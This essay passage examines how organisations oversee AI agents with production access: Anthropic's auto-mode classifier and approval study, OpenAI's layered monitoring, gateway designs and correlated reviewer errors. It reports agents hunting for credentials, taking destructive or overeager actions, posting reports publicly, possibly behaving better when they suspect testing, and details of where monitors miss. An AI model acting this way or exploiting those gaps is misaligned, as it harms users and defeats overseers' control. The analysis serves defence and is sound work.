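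Once a developer adds the missing test and finds a failure, it trains against that failure, and later models do better on the tests that measure it. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Tests that a developer keeps out of training help, and Anthropic's newest models did best on a held-out test of biased reasoning. But a held-out test may miss the same situations as the other tests if the same people wrote both.

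The length of the job matters too. A reminder lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns, and the runs in the September assessment lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A test with only one dangerous request and one answer would miss this kind of failure.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk assessment and says it may be more common than the company believes. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum. The improvement may come from better training, or from the newer models being more aware that they were being evaluated, in which case it might disappear in production.

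The September incidents suggest that test results can make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the simulated repeat, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. The 30% failure rate may therefore overstate how often they would harm a system they recognised as real. Test results would be too optimistic if a model instead behaved better when it noticed a test.

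That is only partly reassuring, because a model can be wrong about whether it is in a test or a real system. Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation for most of its run, and the agent at PocketOS wrongly guessed that its delete command would affect only a test system. Companies build their test environments to look like production, so an agent will often have little evidence of which one it is in.

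## What can monitoring catch before harm is done?

If an organisation cannot rely on the model alone to avoid harm, its monitoring must catch bad actions in time to stop them, without interrupting so much good work that staff won't put up with it.

### Before the action or after it

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures, and which one is useful depends on how quickly the harm happens. The deletion of a volume at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a blocking check could have prevented it, but a review afterward would have come too late.

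Reviewing actions after they happen can still prevent harm that takes many steps. Claude Mythos 5 needed more than a thousand actions to register an account before it could publish its malicious package, so a reviewer working half an hour behind it would probably have had time to intervene. In other cases, the damage grows while the reviewer catches up. Someone deleting databases at Muneeb Akhter's pace would delete about 50 during a half-hour delay.

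Whether monitoring can prevent harm depends on the time between an agent's first suspicious step and its first irreversible one. The PocketOS agent searched for a token before it used one. Anthropic describes a similar case from its incident log, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. Anthropic's blocking check treats the search itself as a violation, so it can stop an agent before the agent has a credential it could misuse.

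The advantage of reviewing a session after it ends is that the reviewer can read all of it and may notice a pattern in steps that looked harmless one at a time. A check that blocks an action before it runs can use only the record up to that point.

### What people catch

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default showed its user each command and waited for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of how well people catch dangerous commands this way. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the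 dangerous command.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused to approve their command. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, a setting in which a language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers also got worse as a session went on, a decline called approval fatigue. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. An agent working through a long outage could easily send an engineer 50 requests in one night.

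Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this study, requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only six, or 5%, of those it allowed. The commands that got past auto mode seem to have been harder for people to catch too, though six cases are too few to be sure.

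In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users' settings are better evidence that they are tired of reviewing. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let almost any command through, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

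Users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them but only 3% of single actions. The two rates measure different things, since a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. Still, they suggest that people think harder about one substantial question than about a stream of small ones. An administrator who reads a plan to purge records older than seven years might ask whether any of them matter in a lawsuit, but is much less likely to ask when approving the fortieth delete command in a row. The agent can still depart from an approved plan, so something has to check the commands that follow.

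### How much the study shows about production work

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results as it made auto mode the default. The testers were working outside their own projects and had little to lose by clicking "approve". An administrator whose customers' records are at risk may read more carefully, although the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

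The study also gives no false-alarm rate. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so blocking 89% is impressive only if other evidence shows that auto mode lets ordinary work through. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

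Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March it wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". In an interview for *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the technology company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, said he uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure.

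Kunsman's habit complicates another of Anthropic's results. The company had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A grade of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

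The lower rate of serious accidents in auto mode may not mean that auto mode prevents them. If engineers tend to switch to manual approval for production work, manual sessions would have more opportunities to damage production, and so a higher accident rate, even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The planted commands are better evidence because every tester faced one and auto mode reviewed the same set.

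Neither result measures how well a rested administrator reviews three requests a day, each with enough context to judge it. That setup is much closer to what Anthropic recommends for production, and its results may be far better than 13.6%.

### How the classifier works

Auto mode sends shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder to the classifier. Fixed rules allow file searches and other tools that cannot change anything. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. Auto mode suspends any user rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

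The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The action runs unless the model flags it, in which case the model goes over the same material in the second stage and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slow, compute-intensive reasoning happens only occasionally.

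The classifier does not receive the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps the classifier from reading instructions planted in a web page or log file. When Anthropic tried including this material, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. A separate detector scans the tool output for planted instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

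The drawback of this design is that the classifier cannot check facts that the agent learned from its tools. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. Microsoft's mistaken shutdown of a virtual machine would also be a difficult case. The classifier might notice a missing command if the agent never started the last of the five safety checks, but if the agent started all five and one failed, the list of commands would look complete.

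Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts from outside the conversation. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, the classifier receives a summary of those changes. It is also given information on whether an upload's destination is public or private. A company could do the same for a database agent by giving the classifier information on which database a migration will run on.

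When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns control to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. Without such a limit, an agent could keep trying variations until one got through. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. But attempts at the same harmful action probably resemble each other, so the classifier would tend to catch or miss them all.

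### How often the classifier is wrong

In March, Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by staff agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage removes nearly all of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions as the first stage alone. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because the overeager actions came from real sessions.

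The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than the usual method, gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 30%. The classifier might therefore miss anywhere from one overeager action in 11 to nearly one in three.

The sample also excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, and no formula can correct for that. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The unnoticed actions may also be the ones a classifier is most likely to miss.

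In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a command that overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

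This kind of mistake matters a great deal in jobs that need dangerous permissions. An on-call engineer who types "get the site back up" has authorised some actions, but it is hard to say whether draining a cell at peak traffic is one of them. The classifier also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agents it checked. If both interpret a vague instruction too broadly, the classifier will miss the agent's mistake.

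Later tests are more encouraging, though they measure different things. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the ones it missed. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to the unseen attacks, where the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

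Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested three Claude models running in auto mode against planted instructions. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the rule of 3/*n* would put the success rate below about 0.4%. Since they covered only 72 scenarios, the bound for new scenarios is closer to 4%.

That test also shows little about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even when they ran with no permission checks. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following ordinary-looking setup instructions that install a malicious package. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, but an agent that administers a database needs such access.

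### Three actions that auto mode stopped

Anthropic uses auto mode for its own staff and has described three actions that auto mode stopped. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to post it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do.

In another case, an agent in a long session tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs running on a shared cluster of machines. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the chips that train AI models. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a review of the log afterwards would have come too late to save the jobs.

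In the remaining case, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account. An agent that sets up access needs permission to assign roles, so narrowing its own permissions would not necessarily have prevented this. Auto mode caught the mismatch because it could compare the role with the request. A fixed rule could have caught it only if somebody had first translated the request into a list of acceptable roles.

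Anthropic selected these successes, so we can't tell from them how many similar actions got through. But they show that a model can catch some harmful uses of a necessary permission, which are the hardest to prevent with permission rules.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Because harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can make most flags false. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. With a miss rate of 17%, the classifier catches 83 of the harmful actions. It also flags 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 4,000, so only about 2% of its roughly 4,083 flags are correct.

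In general, let *b* be the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are real is

*b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The 100 harmful actions are an invented figure, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Harmful actions per million | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
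| 100 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 4,000 | 17% |

The uncertainty in the miss rate barely changes the last column. With 100 harmful actions and a miss rate anywhere from 9% to 30%, between 1.7% and 2.2% of the flags are real. The uncertainty matters much more for the damage, because anywhere from 9 to 30 harmful actions could get through.

If the company had a person review every flag for two minutes, the work would take about 136 hours. The reviewer would see about 48 false alarms for every real danger, which would make approval fatigue very likely. If they did no better than the testers in Anthropic's study, they would refuse about 11 of the 83 harmful actions and approve the other 72. The company would then be safer letting the classifier's decisions stand. The reviewer should do better than the testers because, unlike them, they would know that each command had already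 been flagged, but nobody has shown how much better.

This is why auto mode normally returns a blocked action to the agent instead of asking a person. The agent then usually has to retry only once after a false alarm. A person becomes involved only after repeated blocks, when something is more likely to be wrong.

A count of blocked actions is also a poor measure of how much harm a classifier prevents. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's session transcripts contained at least one block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of harmless 26-action sessions would also contain at least one block. Gusto would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to know whether blocking them prevented any harm.

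The miss rate is even harder to measure in production. In the example with 100 harmful actions, an auditor would have to read about 59,000 unflagged actions to expect to find one miss. Planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands takes much less work, as it did with the human testers, but the result depends on how well the imitations match what agents really do.

The false-alarm rate may also be higher than 0.4% in jobs that require dangerous permissions. Anthropic measured that rate on its employees' use of a coding agent, where few harmless actions look dangerous. Agents that do the work of reliability engineers or database administrators restart servers and delete rows as part of the job, and much of this legitimate work looks like an accident. A classifier tuned on coding work might block these actions far more often, and during an outage a false alarm could delay the repair instead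 of just forcing the agent to retry.

One response is to set different thresholds for different actions. The first stage alone would catch about 93 of the 100 harmful actions, ten more than both stages together, but it would raise about 85,000 false alarms, more than any team could handle. If an agent sends only 200 irreversible commands to production each month, though, the first stage would stop only 17 harmless ones at the same 8.5% false alarm rate, few enough for an engineer to read properly. The company could use the first stage alone for those commands and both stages for everything else.

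Vorwerck's interviews include simpler versions of the same idea. For example, engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands in their settings and use the classifier for the rest. This works for coding agents, which seldom need those commands, but it doesn't help with an agent whose job is to delete things.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI has built a slower and more thorough system for the agents it uses and tests internally. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. Layer 0 uses activation probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity as it works. Layer 1 is a model that reviews what the probes pass on, Layer 2 is an agent that investigates further, and Layer 3 is an automated investigation. OpenAI says the aim is to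 let people intervene before incidents escalate.

The layers solve the same problem as Anthropic's two stages. Lightweight detectors can run all the time, while resource-intensive investigation is practical only for the few cases they pick out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an August account of the new system, says the probes run on every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. The later investigators examine the agent's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

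Anthropic designed its classifier to ignore the agent's reasoning, whereas OpenAI's investigators read it. The two approaches can catch different problems. The reasoning may reveal a harmful purpose behind commands that look ordinary, but if the reasoning hides that purpose, a destructive command may still expose it.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something concerning. If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is sensible for a research run, which can usually wait, but an agent repairing a bank's app cannot always stop without prolonging the outage.

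On this timetable, up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. That may be quick enough to interrupt an agent that is gradually escaping a sandbox, but much too slow to stop a destructive command. A company that copied OpenAI's system to monitor a database agent would still need a check that can block each deletion before it runs.

Monitoring on this scale is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. For the more capable GPT-6 Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

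An earlier version of the system reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real session triggered the highest level of alert, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered a moderate alert, and many of those were OpenAI's tests. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is a useful check, but it doesn't show what share of problems the monitor missed, because employees may have overlooked the same ones.

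OpenAI now also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits samples of current traffic, and has people try to defeat it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside test published by METR, found gaps in the system's coverage as it stood in July, before OpenAI finished a series of changes.

Companies can use monitoring flags to compare models as well as to stop them. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's safety overview for Astra. Astra may misbehave less, or its misbehaviour may be harder to detect. Astra also did better in OpenAI's separate alignment tests, which makes the first explanation more likely. OpenAI regards alignment as its main protection against misbehaviour and values monitoring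 mostly as a way to see how its models act.

When monitoring finds something serious, somebody still has to work out what happened. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation after a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million fragments of files. No team could read all of that in a reasonable time, so the investigators had AI models analyse it, which cost roughly $400,000. They then had to decide how far to trust one AI system's account of what another had done.

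## Can the work be split so that no single agent can do the damage?

A monitor has to recognise every harmful action. Task decomposition instead takes the dangerous permission away from the agent that reads the logs and chooses the repair, and gives it to another component, often a fixed program. A mistake or a planted instruction then has to get past both, which makes the job much safer if they rarely fail together.

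### Two keys and certified procedures

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One is separation of privilege, an observation the paper credits to R. Needham. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. The two-person rule applies the principle to staff. In a computer, the second key can be any condition that must hold before access is allowed, so it need not involve a person.

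David Clark and David Wilson developed a related idea for business records in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military computer security was mostly about keeping secrets, but companies worried more about fraud and error, which people with legitimate access can easily commit.

In their model, staff can change important data only by running procedures that somebody has certified to leave the data in a valid state. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk who records a payment must also make a matching entry, so the accounts still balance. The company also divides each transaction among several people. One clerk orders goods, another confirms their arrival and a third pays the invoice, so no clerk can pay for goods that never came.

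The computer enforces the split with a list of who may run which procedure on which data. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. A procedure that accepts outside input must either turn it into valid data or reject it, which helps protect the system when an agent has read suspicious emails.

The model relies on induction. If the data are valid at the start and every certified procedure keeps valid data valid, the data stay valid however many of those procedures anyone runs. The argument doesn't depend on the user's motives, so it applies equally to a misaligned agent.

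The retailer that has to delete old customer records could use this model. Its agent would lose the right to delete rows and could only start a certified purge procedure, which checks each record's date and skips any record on the legal department's list. The lawyers maintain the list, an administrator certifies the procedure, and the agent decides when to run it and investigates failures. As with a permission rule, if the lawyers leave an old record off the list by mistake, it can still be deleted.

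### How Google divides the work

Google's design for handling outages, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, separates the agent that investigates from the gateway that acts. The agent is AI Operator and the gateway is Actus. Suppose one cell, or group of servers, starts returning errors. The design then works as follows:

1. AI Operator receives the alert, runs several investigations in parallel and decides on a cause. It proposes draining the cell but cannot run the command itself.
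2. Actus gives the agent a list of available tools. When the agent submits a request, Actus fills in the parameters and translates the request into a fixed plan.
3. Actus does a dry run, in which the tool predicts what the command would change without changing anything.
4. Actus checks that the action relates to an open incident, that it does not clash with another action in progress, and that the remaining servers have enough capacity.
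5. If the agent has the authority to act alone and the checks pass, Actus executes the plan. If the risk looks high or production is behaving oddly, Actus asks a human engineer.
6. Actus monitors whether the action worked. AI Operator waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert has not cleared.

A dry run is a good defence against commands that are much broader than intended. For example, a dry run of the retailer's purge without its date condition would predict ten million deletions instead of a few thousand. A dry run would do much less to protect the 900 records needed in the lawsuit, because deleting them would barely change the total.

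Google describes how much an agent may do with five autonomy levels. Software monitors the systems at every level, and the rest of the work is divided like this:

| Level | Investigates | Approves the action | Carries it out | Directs a complex response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | Software | Person | Software | Person |
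| L3, high autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software |

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. Actus can move a request from L3 down to L2 if the situation looks risky.

An agent starts at L2 and reaches L3 only for specific, well-defined situations. To advance, it has to show a statistically significant success rate on incidents for which human experts have verified the correct response. A proposal to "roll back" counts as correct only if it names the exact program and version. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not give AI Operator's success rate, so outsiders cannot tell how good an agent has to be before Google lets it act alone.

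Much of this design is older than AI agents. Google has run a central service that checks production changes for safety since 2009, according to 2018 conference slides published by USENIX. By 2019, Google required every production change to come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited break-glass procedure, according to slides from a later USENIX conference.

One tool for enforcing this rule was the safe proxy, a program that stands between engineers and the systems they change. The systems accept commands only from the proxy, so engineers can't bypass it. Google estimates that the whole programme could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. Its engineers classified a sample of past incident reports and extrapolated from it, so the estimate depends on their judgement in hindsight. The incidents also happened before agents did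 this work.

A gateway is easier to build if agents can request only a few kinds of action. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, a research system whose model must choose from five actions: restarting a service, draining it, shifting traffic, limiting the rate of requests, and rolling back a configuration. A separate verifier can work out how each action would affect connected services, which is much harder for an arbitrary command. But the agent can't make repairs that aren't on the list, so unusual incidents go to a person.

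### What an agent can do with read access

An organisation can get much of an agent's value without letting it change anything. Google has published two figures for tools that help engineers investigate incidents. Both are average times to mitigate an incident, meaning to stop the harm to users.

The smaller figure, a 10% reduction, comes from a tool called Incident Hypothesis. It reads monitoring data, logs and records of similar incidents, then gives the engineer one likely cause and steps for checking it. Google measured the reduction in an A/B test comparing incidents with and without the tool. The tool only provides information, so it achieved this reduction without write access.

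The larger figure, roughly 44%, is for Investigation Dashboards, which collect the relevant evidence for each incident on one page and run automated checks written by product teams. It is weaker evidence because it covers only "supported incidents", which may be the more familiar ones, and because Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not say that it came from an A/B test. The dashboards also let engineers launch repairs from a playbook, so some of the time saved may come from faster repairs.

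In both cases, though, a person decides whether to make a change. A company wary of giving an agent write access could start with these tools and measure how much time its engineers still spend carrying out repairs. If finding the cause takes up most of an outage, write access would save little time.

Some work doesn't need an agent. Malesevic and Heiser, two engineers who co-wrote Google's account, say in a companion post that the company does not need to replace conventional automation that already works. A fixed program that restarts a crashed server cannot follow instructions planted in a log file, because it doesn't interpret the text.

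Work can be split without making an agent worse at its job. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with separate agents for planning, running read-only diagnostic commands and making changes. The agent that makes changes can use only commands on an approved list. Given five attempts at each of 86 test tasks, the system solved 66.3%, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system.

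Yang and colleagues attribute this improvement to separating reading from writing. But their system also has a new kind of memory and an agent that compresses long outputs, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the separation. It does show that a system with divided permissions can outperform one without them.

### How much does a second reviewer add?

An organisation can also require two reviewers to approve an action before it runs. If each reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of harmful actions.

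Reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes provide less protection. Let *m* be the miss rate of each reviewer and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same actions. The chance that both miss a harmful action is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the joint miss rate for independent reviewers, and the second is the extra risk from shared mistakes. With *m* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second reviewer then cuts the number of missed actions by a little under half, instead of by the nine-tenths expected if their mistakes were independent.

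| Correlation between misses | Both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for leading AI models, at least on some tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

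*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar problem with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. By Kohli's measure, the nine votes contained about as much information as two independent votes. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the dataset includes many items on which people disagree.

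Neither experiment tested models on dangerous commands, where errors could be more or less correlated. But both give good reason to doubt that a second model from another company would provide independent approval. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with each other.

### What makes reviewers independent?

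A strong model and a weaker one make more independent errors than two strong models do. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between the errors of leading models and those of smaller, openly available ones was 0.07. The smaller models were wrong about 34% of the time, compared with 8% for the three leading models. If those figures applied to approvals, two leading models would both miss about 4.8% of harmful actions, while a leading model and a small one would both miss about 3.6%.

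So a much worse reviewer could be the better choice for the second review. But if it wrongly rejected a third of harmless actions, engineers would soon stop using it. A company would have to measure how often the two reviewers approve harmful actions and reject harmless ones in its own work before choosing them.

Reviewers can also differ in method. The capacity check in Actus compares numbers, so it can't misread a vague request such as "get the site back up" the way a model might. It can miss problems too, but they are unlikely to be the ones a model misses.

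People seem to make different mistakes from models, but adding a human check doesn't help much if the person misses nearly everything. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, the correlation between the human testers' misses and auto mode's works out to about 0.09, so the two were close to independent. Requiring the testers' approval as well as auto mode's would still have made almost no difference, because the testers caught so few of the commands.

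If two reviewers both rely on the proposing agent's summary, a false statement in it can mislead both, even if they were trained very differently. Each reviewer should therefore be able to look up the important facts directly.

Google requires similar separation when agents write software. The agent that writes the code must be isolated from the agent that writes the tests or reviews the result, so that the first agent's assumptions do not pass to the second. If both agents run on the same model, though, they may still share mistakes that come from its training.

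### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A gateway that checks each action separately can approve actions that are each safe alone but dangerous together. Suppose a region has five equal cells, each at 65% of capacity. Draining one leaves the other four at about 81%, which is safe. If two agents ask to drain different cells at the same moment, each request passes the capacity check, but granting both leaves the remaining three cells at 108%. Google's check for clashing actions is meant to prevent this.

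Amazon had a serious failure of this kind in October 2025, in conventional automation rather than AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the Planner wrote plans for directing traffic to the DynamoDB database service, and other programs, called Enactors, carried them out by updating DNS, the internet's address book. AWS had split the work this way to keep the service available rather than to guard against harmful plans.

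Before applying a plan, each Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use. One Enactor passed this check but then ran unusually slowly. While it was working, another applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor's check was now out of date, and it overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the service in the region.

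Checking, applying and cleaning up were all normal steps, but their timing made them destructive. Customers had trouble reaching DynamoDB for almost three hours, and other services were affected into the next afternoon. AWS switched off both programs worldwide until it could fix the fault.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of any system that remembers the result of an earlier authority check. The same advice applies to approvals at L2. If Actus does a dry run at 3:00 a.m. and the engineer approves the plan at 3:20, the dry run's result may be out of date. The gateway should repeat its checks immediately before acting and block conflicting changes until it has finished.

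Small steps can also add up over a longer period. Microsoft notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident and change its plan between any two of them. Those later changes go unchecked if a person approves only the original plan. And if the gateway checks only single steps, an agent can delete a large table in small pieces. The gateway therefore has to keep running totals, as with the retailer's nightly limit, or check the condition of the whole system after each change.

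### What the reviewer does not know

An agent that proposes an action usually has some control over the evidence for it, because it chooses which logs to read, which cause to suggest and which facts to include. An engineer who receives a confident explanation at 3 a.m. may check whether the action fits the explanation without checking whether the explanation is right.

A gateway can avoid part of this problem by checking facts itself. Actus checks capacity directly instead of relying on the agent's report. The check for an open incident is weaker because it shows only that something is wrong. It would be even weaker if a company's agents could open incidents, because they could then create the justification for their own requests.

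Even a proposal aimed at a real fault may be useless. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test of agents on extended reliability work, agents that acted usually chose the right service but applied a remedy that did not fix it. One agent took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults that were never repaired. A gateway that checked for an open incident and spare capacity might well have approved most of those actions. Such a gateway can reject an unsafe repair much more easily than an ineffective one, and an ineffective restart can still interrupt service for customers.

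Dividing the work can also cause mistakes by leaving each agent with less information. In the system that Yang and colleagues built, the planning agent sees only a compressed version of each command's output, so that long logs don't overwhelm it. But if the compression drops a line showing that a backup is running, the planner may order a restart that ruins the backup. The agent that makes changes can run another check before acting, but this helps only if it knows what to look for.

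Restoring this context brings back some of the original risk. A reviewer that reads the full logs is more likely to notice the backup, but it also reads any instructions an attacker has planted in them. One compromise is to give the reviewer a few facts from trusted sources, such as whether a backup is running, but not the surrounding text.

Each handover also takes time. Google gives the agents that gather evidence for an alert only about two minutes, because any delay in mitigation is harmful. At L2, the incident continues while an engineer reads the proposal. AI Operator posts its full investigation when it passes an incident to an engineer, so the engineer does not have to start again. A company can reduce the delay further by letting low-risk repairs run without approval, but it then relies entirely on the gateway's checks for those repairs.

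### The gateway still holds the permission

Splitting the work moves the dangerous permission but doesn't remove it. Actus can drain cells even though AI Operator can't, so a fault in Actus could cause the damage the design is meant to prevent.

Facebook had a similar failure on 4 October 2021, with no AI involved. During routine maintenance, somebody issued a command meant to assess the spare capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres instead. Facebook (2021) explains that an audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

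The command was only supposed to measure something, so the case also shows the risk of relying on untested dry runs. A dry run protects production only if the software behind it changes nothing, and engineers have to test that first.

The outage also broke many of the internal tools that engineers normally used for repairs, so Facebook had to send people into the data centres. A gateway can fail in the same way if it depends on the systems it is supposed to repair. Engineers then need a break-glass route around it. If an agent can also use that route, it has the dangerous permission again.

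Saltzer and Schroeder give two further reasons to be cautious about a central gateway. They advise designers to minimise the mechanisms that all users depend on, and a central gateway is one. They also warn that errors in protective software go unnoticed in normal use, because users seldom try to do anything forbidden. A gateway could approve thousands of good requests without anyone learning that it would also approve a harmful one. To find out, its owners have to send it harmful requests in a test environment.

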